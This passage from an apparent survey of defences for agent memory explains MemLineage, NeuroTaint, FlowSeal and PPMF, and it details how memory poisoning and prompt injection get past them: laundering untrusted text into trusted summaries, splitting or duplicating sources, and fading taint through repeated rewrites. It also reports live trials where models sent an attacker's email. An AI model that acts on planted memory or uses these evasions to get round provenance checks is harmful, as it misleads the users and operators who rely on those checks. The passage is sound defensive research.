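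## How MemLineage signs memories and weighs their sources

Sightline and the regeneration method estimate which sources influenced an answer when the model generates it. An agent with memory may need that estimate weeks later, when a gate has to check a payment or someone discovers that a source was bad. *MemLineage*, a design that Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou published in May 2026, stores the estimate with each memory and signs the whole record so that tampering can be detected.

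### What the software stores

When an agent saves a memory, MemLineage creates a record containing the text, its writer, the time and a trust level. The record also lists the memory's parents, which are the items in the model's input when it wrote the text, and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. The trust levels run from least to most restrictive: 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted material), 2 (derived from untrusted material) and 3 (external). The scale has no separate level for tool results, which the paper elsewhere calls semi-trusted, so an operator would have to decide where Acme's registry entry belongs.

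Each registered writer, such as the user, an agent or a tool, signs its records with a private key. The signature covers every other field in the record, including the trust level and the parents. When the agent retrieves a memory, the software checks the signature against a list of registered public keys and discards the record if the check fails.

Checking signatures cannot show that a whole record is missing, so MemLineage also keeps a Merkle log. For each record, it adds a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the record's identifier and signature. It then hashes these fingerprints in pairs and repeats the process on the results until one value, the root, remains. Changing or removing any entry changes the root. Proving that a record belongs to a log of 256 entries requires only eight other hashes.

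To delete a memory, the software appends a marker that names the memory and gives a reason. The original fingerprint stays in the log, so nobody can remove a record unnoticed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, found little reporting of such tamper-evident records. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing a memory took only about 0.2 milliseconds, and verifying one took less than 0.1.

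### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the writer's key signed this exact text, trust level and list of parents, but not that the trust level was correct.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrate the gap with a scripted two-session example. In the first session, the agent reads an outside vendor's document and saves a summary under the user's key. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and then tries to send an email. A system that relies on signatures alone lets the email go out, because the summary carries a genuine signature from a trusted writer and nothing in that signature shows that an outside document shaped the text. MemLineage also records the document as the summary's parent, so the summary gets level 3 and the gate blocks the email.

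### The riskiest strong parent

The parent lists form a derivation graph, in which an edge runs from each source to every memory the model wrote with that source in its input. MemLineage computes a new memory's trust level from this graph:

trust(c) = max over all parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p).

Here, c is the new memory, w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold the operator sets. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new memory therefore takes the level of its riskiest parent among those weighted above τ. If every weight is 1 and τ is below 1, this is the ordinary join, as in FIDES.

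Ouyang and Hou prove a property they call Untrusted-Path Persistence. In a chain of memories p₀ → p₁ → … → pₖ, where each is a parent of the next, if trust(p₀) ≥ 2 and every weight along the chain exceeds τ, then trust(pₖ) ≥ 2. The proof is by induction, since a parent at level 2 or above passes on at least level 2 to its child whenever the weight between them exceeds τ.

The theorem holds for chains of any length and across any number of sessions. But it requires the software to have recorded every edge and given each one a high enough weight, which is the hard part. A single weak edge loses the taint on that path, and everything the agent later derives from the mislabelled memory starts out labelled clean.

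Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish a source that influenced a result from one that supports it, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. MemLineage's edges track only influence, so a strong edge from the registry to a note does not show that the registry supports the note's content.

### Three ways to set the weights

The simplest method, which the paper calls Coarse, gives every parent a weight of 1. It misses no recorded parent, but it marks a memory as untrusted even if the untrusted page was irrelevant.

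Another method asks a second language model to score how much each parent influenced the new text. Suppose the agent writes "Acme is paid on the 1st" with the user's message and the web page in its input. The second model might give the message 0.9 and the page 0.05. With τ = 0.30, the page's score is too low to count, and the agent can use the date to schedule a payment. But as with Sightline, the original text stays, so a wrong score leaves the page's influence in a memory labelled as trusted.

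The judge reads text that an attacker may have written, so an injection could manipulate it. To reduce this risk, the software passes the parents as quoted data and tells the judge to treat them only as data. It also limits the judge to 20 parents and 2,000 characters of each. These limits make the judge harder to overwhelm, but it cannot assess the influence of anything they leave out.

The last method adds up the model's attention to each parent, which requires access to the model's internals. The paper presents this as its strongest method but leaves measuring it to future work. A source that receives almost no attention can still reverse an output, as the counterexample by Xu and colleagues showed.

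All three methods depend on a complete list of parents, and the software that connects MemLineage to an agent may not provide one. By default, it lists only the results of the most recent retrieval as the next memory's parents. If the agent retrieved the Acme web page and then a calendar, the page could still be in the model's input but missing from the list.

### How a taint can fade

To test the threshold, Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with a script that returns a lower weight at each step of a chain. The weight at step k is

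wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1).

The table shows whether the last memory in the chain still carries the taint.

| Step | Weight | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | tainted | tainted | tainted |
| 2 | 0.630 | tainted | tainted | tainted |
| 3 | 0.441 | tainted | tainted | lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | tainted | tainted | lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | tainted | lost | lost |

With a threshold of 0.30, the taint survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. A higher threshold weakens the protection because fewer parents meet it. An operator who tested only a single summary would set the threshold too high.

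Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 for chains of up to five steps. On the same schedule, the weight would fall to 0.074 at the eighth step, so the taint would be lost there instead. An agent that consolidates its notes every night would reach that step in just over a week.

However, the schedule is an assumption. The formula compares each memory only with its direct parents and does not multiply weights along the chain, so a judge that gave every faithful paraphrase a weight of 0.9 would preserve the taint indefinitely. A script cannot show whether real judges become less confident after several rewrites, so this would have to be tested empirically.

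### Splitting one source into five

The threshold has another weakness if the weights of a memory's parents add up to 1. Attention weights work this way because a model divides its attention at each step among the earlier tokens. The formula compares each parent's weight with the threshold separately, so several parents can each fall below it even when their combined weight is above it.

Suppose the agent writes the Acme note from the user's message and a web page with the account number ending in 4471, and the page accounts for 40% of the influence. If five pages repeat the same number instead, they might share that 40% equally. With illustrative weights and τ = 0.30, the rule gives these results:

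| Parents of the Acme note | Weight of each page | Total weight of the pages | Resulting trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message and one page | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 (external) |
| User's message and five pages | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 (trusted) |
| Four pages and nothing else | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 (trusted) |

The failure in the last row can happen without an attacker. A note that draws equally on four web pages and nothing else would be labelled trusted, because each page has a weight of 0.25, below the 0.30 threshold. The weights add up to 1, so at most three parents can exceed 0.30, and the rule would fail most often when an agent merges many notes at once.

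Adding up the weights of all untrusted parents and comparing the total with the threshold would catch both cases. But it would not help with a long note in which the account number is a small detail. The page might contribute only 5% of the influence, even though those four digits decide where the money goes.

The paper does not require weights to add up to 1, so a judge could give all five pages a high score. But a judge might also decide that no single page was essential, which was the removal test's result for duplicated sources. Coarse avoids this problem entirely.

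### When no parent is strong

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the memory gets level 0. Ouyang and Hou call this conservative because the software does not attribute a memory to an untrusted source without evidence, but they later acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the gate. It also means that a failure of the judge can make an untrusted memory count as trusted. When the judge times out or loses its connection, the software assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe this as triggering safety, but a low weight can keep an untrusted parent below the threshold, so the memory can still get level 0.

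An operator can reverse the default, so that a memory with no strong parent counts as derived from untrusted material. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested both defaults on an imitation of MemLineage. The stricter one cut attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but also blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear.

Ouyang and Hou examine three strategies for an attacker who knows the rule, with one scripted check for each setting:

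| Strategy | Setting | Default rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory has no recorded parent | none | action runs | block every sensitive action based on such a memory |
| Trusted parents outweigh the untrusted one | untrusted weight 0.20, τ = 0.30 | action runs | count any weight above 0 |
| Repeated rewriting lowers the weight | fifth step, weight 0.22, τ = 0.30 | action runs | lower τ for long chains |

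The default rule did block the action when the untrusted weight was 0.50 and after a single rewrite. The stricter rules blocked all three cases in the table. Only the rule for memories without parents blocked any of the paper's four harmless workflows, but the one it blocked is important. A user's direct instruction to remember something has no parent, so under this rule the agent could no longer act on "pay Acme on the 1st" without a fresh confirmation.

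Exempting memories the user wrote herself would solve this if the writer field were reliable. But in the two-session example, the software saved the summary of the vendor's document under the user's key, so the exemption would have covered that summary too.

Counting any weight above 0 would be equivalent to Coarse if the judge gave every parent at least a small score. The agent would then make an extra model call for each memory without any gain in usefulness.

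### The gate's five verdicts

When the agent retrieves a memory, the software places it in the model's input between markers that show its trust level. Before a sensitive tool call runs, the gate reads these markers and looks for untrusted memories that the call's arguments mention. It does not rely on the model's account of which memories it used. The operator can also specify which kinds of sources may supply each argument. For example, the operator might allow a calendar entry to supply a payment date but not an account number.

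The gate can return one of five verdicts:

- **Allow:** no untrusted memory matches the call, so it runs.
- **Deny:** the software refuses the call and tells the agent why.
- **Require user:** the agent waits for the user's decision.
- **Strip and retry:** the software removes the untrusted memories from the input and asks the model to propose the call again.
- **Repair and retry:** the software replaces only the unauthorised argument with a value from a trusted source, and records both sources.

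If the agent proposes to pay the account ending 4471, and the user has saved a verified invoice with a different account number, the gate can substitute the number from the invoice. If the web page is the only source, the gate has nothing to substitute, so it denies the call. But repair does not check whether the trusted value is current, so an old invoice could send the payment to an account Acme has since closed.

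In scripted tests with 13 calls that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a gate that tainted the whole context completed none of the intended actions. Rules for individual arguments completed nine and blocked all 13 attacker values. The whole-context gate models only the general idea behind designs such as RTW-A, which Ouyang and Hou did not run.

### What the tests measured

The main test compared MemLineage with an undefended agent and with a version that had signatures and the log but no derivation graph. It covered three attacks:

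| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a registered key plants a memory | succeeds | fails | fails |
| The agent saves a planted memory under its own key | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| The model turns untrusted text into a new memory | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Ouyang and Hou scripted the attacks and the agent's behaviour, so each cell represents a single fixed outcome. Repeating the test 1,000 times gave identical results, which shows that the software is deterministic but adds no evidence about real agents. MemLineage used Coarse, which counts every recorded parent, so the results do not test the weights. The zeros show that the software carries a label from source to gate when all the parents are recorded, but not how often a real agent would record the right ones.

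Trials with live models provide some evidence that the gate is needed. In the two-session workflow, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though so few trials can't rule out a true rate of up to 16% with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini sent it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, while GPT-5.2 never tried to send it. The difference MemLineage makes therefore depends on how readily the model follows the planted text.

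AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so it can test MemLineage's gate but not its derivation graph. The researchers ran six combinations of a banking task and an attack, then repeated them with an agent they had set up to treat text from tools as trusted instructions.

| Defence | Attacks, normal agent | Tasks completed, normal agent | Attacks, vulnerable agent | Tasks completed, vulnerable agent |
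|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

For denial with the normal agent, the paper's results section reports four completed tasks, but its discussion reports two. Strip and retry was inefficient because the model kept proposing the same payment. With the vulnerable agent, the gate blocked 31 calls under strip and retry, compared with four under repair.

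The test of repair took its trusted bill details from the benchmark's correct answers, which a deployed agent would not have. The agent would need another reliable source, such as a bank's invoice records or a verified contact list. The test therefore supports the repair mechanism, but it does not show that a trustworthy replacement value will usually be available.

### Finding everything derived from a bad source

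Suppose the agent has used the company registry as a trusted source, and the operator then learns that someone had tampered with it. The derivation graph can be used to find the affected memories, including paraphrases that comparing texts would miss. The software starts at the registry entry, finds every memory that lists it as a parent, then finds the children of those memories, and continues until there are no more.

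For this search, the software should follow weak edges too. MemLineage stores the weight of every listed parent, even when that weight is below the threshold, so an operator can review memories that the original rule treated as unaffected. But the signed records still contain the old trust levels, so the software has to recompute the levels from the graph or issue new signed records.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe what to do with the memories found this way. Their software first withdraws all of them, so that the agent cannot use a bad memory during the repair. It then rebuilds some from the remaining valid sources, starting with the memories that others depend on. A rebuilt memory returns to use only if it passes a check and every repaired memory it depends on has also returned.

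In tests, six existing memory systems left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none because it is designed to withdraw everything the graph reaches, and the tests assumed a complete graph. A missing edge would leave a bad memory in use.

After corrections, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the potentially repairable items on a tool-use benchmark and 33.1% on a memory benchmark. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% and 5.1%, respectively, because many items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more and took 1.3 to 1.8 times the resources. An agent can therefore lose much of what it derived from a bad source, even if the software traces all of those items perfectly.

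*PACMI* (2026) also includes decisions in its graph, so an operator can trace invalid evidence through a memory and a claim to the decision that relied on them. This helps the operator identify the payments that need checking, but it cannot reverse them.

### Permanent records and deletion

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives users a right to have their personal data erased. MemLineage's log never removes anything, but it contains only hashes, so the software could erase a memory's text and keep its hash. It would also have to erase the rest of the record, which includes a hash of the original source. If the source was a short code, someone could recover it by hashing every possible code.

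Erasing one record may leave its content in summaries. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes the message and everything the model derived from it. Kumiho, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), doesn't meet this standard because it keeps every version for auditing and only excludes outdated ones from normal searches.

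LinEra, the deletion system mentioned earlier, keeps the stored files but makes them unreadable. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, encrypt each memory with a key computed from the keys of its parents:

k = KDF(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ … ‖ kₘ ‖ s).

Here, k₁ to kₘ are the parents' keys, s is a secret value for the new memory, ‖ means joining values end to end, and KDF is a one-way function that produces a new key. If the software destroys a source's key, nobody can compute its descendants' keys any more. This also works for backups the operator cannot edit.

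The researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had Qwen2.5-7B write the agent's memory, and then deleted the secrets. They assumed an attacker had all the files and the remaining keys. Ordinary deletion left 70 of the secrets exposed, and encryption that ignored derivation left 67 exposed. LinEra left none exposed when it recorded everything in the model's input as a parent. When it recorded only the three most similar items, the attacker could still learn the topic of 13 secrets.

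Those 13 cases are also relevant to MemLineage's threshold. Similarity is a cruder measure than a judge's score, but both methods drop parents that seem unimportant, and in those cases the dropped parents had influenced what a real model wrote.

Ameur and colleagues also explain why deleting sources erased far fewer memories when the model read less before writing. If an operator deletes a random share p of the sources, a memory written from f sources has a chance of about (1 − p)^f of surviving. The same formula gives the chance that a memory stays untainted if a random share p of the sources is untrusted. With p = 1%, that chance is about 96% for a memory written from four sources and 16% for one written from 180.

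In these tests, agents that wrote notes from four turns at a time answered questions better than agents that summarised whole sessions, scoring 31.8 and 27.8 respectively for word overlap with the correct answers. However, such notes cannot combine facts from distant conversations, and combining them is one reason to consolidate memory.

LinEra's guarantee does not cover a secret that the user repeated in another message, or copies that left the system before the deletion. LinEra leaves the derivation graph unencrypted because it needs the parent lists to compute the keys. Someone who obtains the files can still see that a deleted memory existed, when the agent saved it, and how many other memories came from it.

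## How NeuroTaint judges by meaning whether information flowed

MemLineage decides which sources count when the agent writes a memory, and later memories inherit that decision. NeuroTaint, an auditing tool from April 2026, keeps every recorded source. After the agent makes a sensitive tool call, such as sending an email or running code, NeuroTaint searches the log for evidence that untrusted text ended up in the call or led the agent to make it. This is too late to stop the call, but it can help an operator find out what went wrong and which memories to withdraw.

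### A graph that connects sessions

NeuroTaint records each tool call as a node in a graph, along with the call's arguments, taint labels and session. Each edge has a label, the kind of evidence behind it and a confidence score. When the agent saves a memory, NeuroTaint stores the taint labels next to the text. It writes the graph to disk at the end of each session and reloads it at the start of the next.

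In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast in Mem0. Three days later, it retrieves the note and uses it in a report. The second session's log doesn't show where the note came from, but the graph connects the report to the forecast.

This connection alone does not count as a flow, because an agent can retrieve a note and then ignore it. NeuroTaint reports a flow only if it finds the source's content in the call or concludes that the agent would have acted differently without the source.

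### Looking for the source's content

The search for content starts with the check that needs the least computation. The software adds a random code to the text a tool returns and looks for that code in later calls. A match is strong evidence, but a summary can easily drop the code. NeuroTaint says the code should survive summaries that cut off the end of a long document, which is puzzling because the software adds it there.

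If the code is missing, the software measures how much text the source and the call's argument share:

overlap = |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|).

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts. An overlap of 0.15 is enough to report a flow. As written, the formula allows gaps between the characters, so a long page would match almost any short argument. The paper's examples refer to contiguous overlap, which would be a more useful test.

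If a payment's account field and a web page both contain "4471", the overlap is 4/4 = 1. It would still be 1 if the user had typed those digits from a paper invoice, because the formula measures resemblance and the same text can come from more than one place.

For rewritten text, NeuroTaint uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It compares them by cosine similarity,

similarity = (e_source · e_argument) / (‖e_source‖ ‖e_argument‖),

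which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The threshold is 0.60 for ordinary comparisons and 0.85 for content retrieved from memory. In the paper's example, a web page asks for all emails to go to an outside archive, and the agent's draft recommends copying in the archiving service as best practice. The wording changes, but the meaning doesn't. The archive's address appears in both texts, however, which makes this an easier case than a complete paraphrase.

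A planted sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long page, so the software also splits the page into groups of sentences and compares each group with the argument.

### Would the agent have acted anyway?

Some sources change what an agent does without leaving any of their text in the call. In another of the paper's examples, an email presented as a policy update leads the agent to forward ordinary customer messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages contain nothing from the policy email.

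When the content checks find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the suspect source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found." A judge model then compares the original history with the altered one to assess whether the agent would still have made the same call. If it judges that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

The paper defines this influence by what would happen if the agent ran on the altered history, and its example describes querying the agent again. But under the published prompt, the judge only predicts the result. This takes much less compute than a rerun, averaging 457 tokens per query, but the prediction may be wrong. The attacker's text could also mislead this judge, as it could MemLineage's.

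*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a claim about why an agent acted needs either a rerun or an estimator validated against reruns. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for such reruns, reports that the best methods on one benchmark identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. Finding that step in a long log is harder than answering NeuroTaint's yes-or-no question, but the low accuracy is a reason to check a judge's predictions against real runs.

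Reruns can also go wrong if the saved snapshot is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the failure rate was 5% and in 20 when it was 20%, because the snapshot did not include the position in the random number sequence. When the snapshot included it, every copy matched the original. The test used no language model. With a commercial model whose answers vary, an auditor would have to run each version several times and compare how often the action occurs.

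Merged memories make the counterfactual harder to interpret. The Acme note contains the user's payment date and the page's account number. If the software replaces the whole note, the agent no longer knows when to pay, so a payment on the 1st to an account the user has confirmed would seem to depend on the page. The test would have to remove only what came from the page, but identifying that part is the problem the test is meant to solve.

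### What TaintBench measured

The NeuroTaint paper introduces TaintBench, which tests whether a tool can identify flows. It has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive call in half of the 400 scenarios. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini and ran each scenario five times, and the majority verdict counted as the result.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
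|---|---|---|
| Flows found | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of flows found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES gave the right answer in 202 of 400 scenarios, about as often as random guessing would, and a tool that flagged everything would have had a higher F1 of 0.667. These results are weak evidence of how well FIDES protects an agent, because it is meant to restrict a call even when the untrusted text turns out not to have mattered, and TaintBench counts that as a false alarm. In 94 of the 106 false alarms, the scenario contained a source and a sensitive call but no flow between them.

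The missed flows are harder to explain, because such a cautious rule should miss very little within a session if the labels are right. But the FIDES baseline flagged nothing in four frameworks, which suggests a problem with how the test connected it to them. It also found only 5 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, while NeuroTaint found 28. This difference is more informative, because NeuroTaint saves labels between sessions and the experiments on FIDES never tested that.

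The systems performed almost equally on two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of flows. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu.

The paper says its ablation shows that each check is necessary, but the results it gives are recall rates for different kinds of evidence, not runs with a check switched off:

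| Evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared text | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Several fragments of a source | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Counterfactual | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

The counterfactual test accounts for 37 of the flows found. Without it, overall recall would have been 0.75, assuming no other check caught those flows.

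The audit averages 0.25 seconds per run and doesn't delay the agent, since it happens after the run. It also leaves fewer cases for a stronger model to review. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios, it correctly marked 179 as unsafe and raised no false alarms.

### How similarity goes wrong

Of the 13 flows NeuroTaint missed, ten had to be recognized by similarity of meaning. In seven of those ten, the content had been rewritten several times, and each rewrite moved the wording further from the source until the similarity fell below the threshold. Repeatedly consolidating a memory would have the same effect. Among the 20 frameworks, NeuroTaint's recall was lowest on Mem0, the memory product in the forecast example, where it found 7 of 10 flows.

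NeuroTaint can raise a false alarm when an agent's output is on the same topic as an untrusted source but doesn't come from it. TaintBench includes 14 such scenarios, and NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all of them, compared with nine for FIDES. They make up only 7% of the scenarios without a flow, so they barely affect overall precision. If they made up half, precision would fall to about 0.65.

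An agent's memory may well contain many such cases. A user's note that Acme is paid on the 1st and a web page about Acme's payment terms are on the same topic, even if the page did not influence the note. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more paraphrases.

The reported precision may also be too high. The paper mentions a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the scenarios without a flow, the choice of threshold relied on knowing which scenarios had no flow, and an auditor of a real log wouldn't know that.

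The benchmark also has a problem with stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Its designers suggest that the model often blocked the attack before it reached the sensitive call. TaintBench still counts such a scenario as a missed flow, because its labels are based on the flow each scenario was meant to produce.

### When two pages say the same thing

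Suppose the agent reads two identical web pages saying that Acme will stop deliveries unless it is paid today. The agent pays at once, using the account and amount the user gave it. The payment contains no text from either page, so NeuroTaint applies the counterfactual test, replacing one source at a time. The table assumes that the judge predicts the agent's behaviour correctly.

| Pages left in the history | Does the agent pay today? | What the test would conclude |
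|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | The original action |
| Page B only | Yes | Page A had no influence |
| Page A only | Yes | Page B had no influence |
| Neither | No | NeuroTaint does not run this test |

Both pages pass the test, although together they caused the payment. NeuroTaint reports both sources when an action needs both, because removing either one prevents the action. The test fails when either source alone would have been enough, which an attacker could exploit by publishing the same claim twice.

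Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured a similar failure in questions about long documents. They covered the place where a benchmark located the answer and left a copy visible elsewhere. Across four models, 41 to 56% of correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once the researchers covered every known copy. Each model's figure rests on only 25 to 32 answers. Copies were fairly common in a separate sample of 154 questions, where 19.5% had one outside the listed location.

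Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether an answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact in that passage, and which copy of the fact the model used. Covering one passage tests only whether the answer needs that passage, while covering every copy tests whether it depends on the fact. Neither test identifies the copy the model used, so an auditor may be able to show that the payment depended on the claim about deliveries but not which page the model took the claim from.

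Methods that score each source have the same difficulty. *ContextCite* (2024) estimates scores from many runs with different sources removed, and its developers expect it to struggle when the response changes only if every copy of a source is removed. When Yuan and colleagues tested it, a passage with copies received about a third of the score of a passage without them. The same splitting can push each parent below MemLineage's threshold.

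A model may also know a fact from training and so give the same answer even after the software removes every document. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that removing a single passage separated claims by their true source only slightly better than chance, with scores of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance.

One remedy is to keep removing sources until the result changes. *TracLLM* (2025) does this by removing the texts that seem most influential in each round. In a test with ten planted instructions, it found 80% of them, and 93% of the texts it removed were planted. Another remedy is to search for copies first. Yuan and colleagues' automatic search achieved 78% of the effect of covering all the copies they knew of, though it missed many.

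The simplest remedy is to replace all untrusted material at once. In the Acme case, this would show that the payment depended on the pages but not which one, which is enough for a gate that decides whether to allow the payment. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning before a tool call runs, testing whether the user's task would still justify the call if the material returned by tools could supply facts but not redirect the agent.

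An agent with memory also makes its own copies, so after consolidation the same claim may appear in the original page, a note about it and a later summary. NeuroTaint's graph could trace the note and summary back to the page, so that the software could replace all three together. Two websites that independently repeat a claim have no such connection.

### Checking private data before it leaves

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that uses a judgement about meaning to decide whether a message may leave the agent. FlowSeal protects private records from people who try to obtain them through ordinary requests. For example, an outsider might ask the agent to remove the false entries from a list of health claims, to learn from the remaining entries which claims are true.

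The software registers each private record with its owner and permitted readers. It then checks every call that writes or shares something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and stops messages to blocked ones. For any other recipient, a separate model call receives the proposed message and the protected records that the recipient isn't authorised to see. This call doesn't include the conversation, so an outsider's explanation of why the request is harmless can't influence the result directly. The model answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

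In lattice terms, content c may go to destination d if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The paper proves that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof shows that the agent can't bypass the checker, but the checker's accuracy has to be tested. The paper rejects embedding similarity for this task because it doesn't reliably track leakage in short or restructured messages.

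With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, FlowSeal reduced the share of private items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5% when the outsider presented the request as work on a shared document. In the attack based on deleting false entries, it fell from 75.6% to 2.3%. The comparison was with an agent whose prompt contained detailed rules for obtaining consent. Replacing parts of FlowSeal shows how much depends on the checker:

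| Setup | Items leaked, shared document | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rules in the prompt only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| FlowSeal, checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| FlowSeal, checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| FlowSeal without the software that intercepts calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Labels alone would have made the agent useless in this test, because every recipient was unknown and the records' owners ignored requests for permission. The checker restored nearly all of the lost usefulness. Oddly, blocking everything leaked slightly more than using the checker, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little.

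FlowSeal also often withholds information when sharing would be right. In a test where the owners would have consented, it delivered only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6% for four other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often. It added $0.017 to the cost of a run and increased the delay by 37%.

### The cost of a wrong judgement

If the checker wrongly returns BLOCKED, the agent has to rewrite a harmless message or ask for permission, but wrongly returning SAFE lets it disclose private information, which can't be undone. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could also spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. The checker also can't protect unregistered records, which is why FlowSeal released a health detail in one trace.

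A low leak rate can still be a risk if an attacker can repeat the attack. In the attack based on deleting entries, 2.4% of runs leaked at least one item. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one leak would reach one half after about 29 attempts.

FlowSeal's SAFE judgement applies to a single message and leaves the label on the record. If an agent used a similar judgement to remove taint from a memory, an error would carry over into later summaries. NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the flows in TaintBench, and a gate that relied on its verdicts would treat the affected calls as free of untrusted influence.

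A content checker is also less suited to integrity than to confidentiality. A secret usually has to appear in a message in some form to leak, although the list of health claims shows that it can also leak through what the agent leaves out. An untrusted page can cause harm without contributing any content. With the two Acme pages, a checker would find that the account and the amount came from the user, not the pages, even though the pages were the reason for the payment.

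## How PPMF labels each claim in a summary separately

Suppose a web page tells its visitors to resume "workflow PM-A011" whenever they set up a monitor. An agent reads the page and saves a summary that describes PM-A011 as the user's own workflow for monitors. In a later session, the user asks for help with a monitor, and the agent runs the workflow because it looks like something she always does. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate laundering. In one of the paper's tests, PM-A011 stood for posting a review, and an undefended agent posted it.

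The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), a defence from July 2026, keeps labels outside the text, as FIDES and MemLineage do. Unlike them, it tries to label each claim in a summary by the sources that support that claim, so that one untrusted page does not taint the whole summary.

### Fields the model cannot write

PPMF stores each memory as a record with six fields,

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e),

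where c is the text, s its source, τ its trust level, h the history of its transformations, r its risk labels, and e a flag for content that derives from outside. The model writes only the text. The platform fills in the source according to the channel through which the content arrived, and it records a confirmation only when the user gives one through the interface.

There are six trust levels, from lowest to highest:

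unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system.

As in Biba's model, a higher level means more trust. "Trusted tool" describes the tool, not its output, which takes the lowest level of anything the tool read. When a trusted browser tool fetches a web page, the result is therefore still external.

### The least trusted supporting source

A claim, in this design, is a part of a memory that could supply an argument to a tool call, such as an account, a recipient or a file. The inheritance rule for a claim q in a memory m is

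auth(q, m) ⪯ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) },

where the oᵢ are the messages, pages and tool results behind the memory, and supp(q) contains those that support q. A claim therefore has no more authority than its least trusted supporting source. FIDES would count everything in the model's input, and MemLineage everything that influenced the text strongly enough.

Only a recorded confirmation can raise the level, and it must match the user, target, class of risk and scope. The scope may include an expiry date or a limit on the amount. This endorsement is narrower than the one in *PerMIT*, which covers any later use of a value with the same tool. However, Xu and colleagues used only yes-or-no confirmations in their experiments, without dates or limits.

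Because the rule takes a minimum, a second source can lower a claim's authority but never raise it. If the user types the digits 4471 and a web page also contains them, the number counts as external until the user confirms it. An outsider who publishes a genuine account number could therefore make it unusable without confirmation. TMA-NM instead considers whether independent corroboration might raise trust.

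### From a tool call back to its memories

When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software looks for the memories behind it:

1. If the call cites memories by their identifiers, the software uses those memories.
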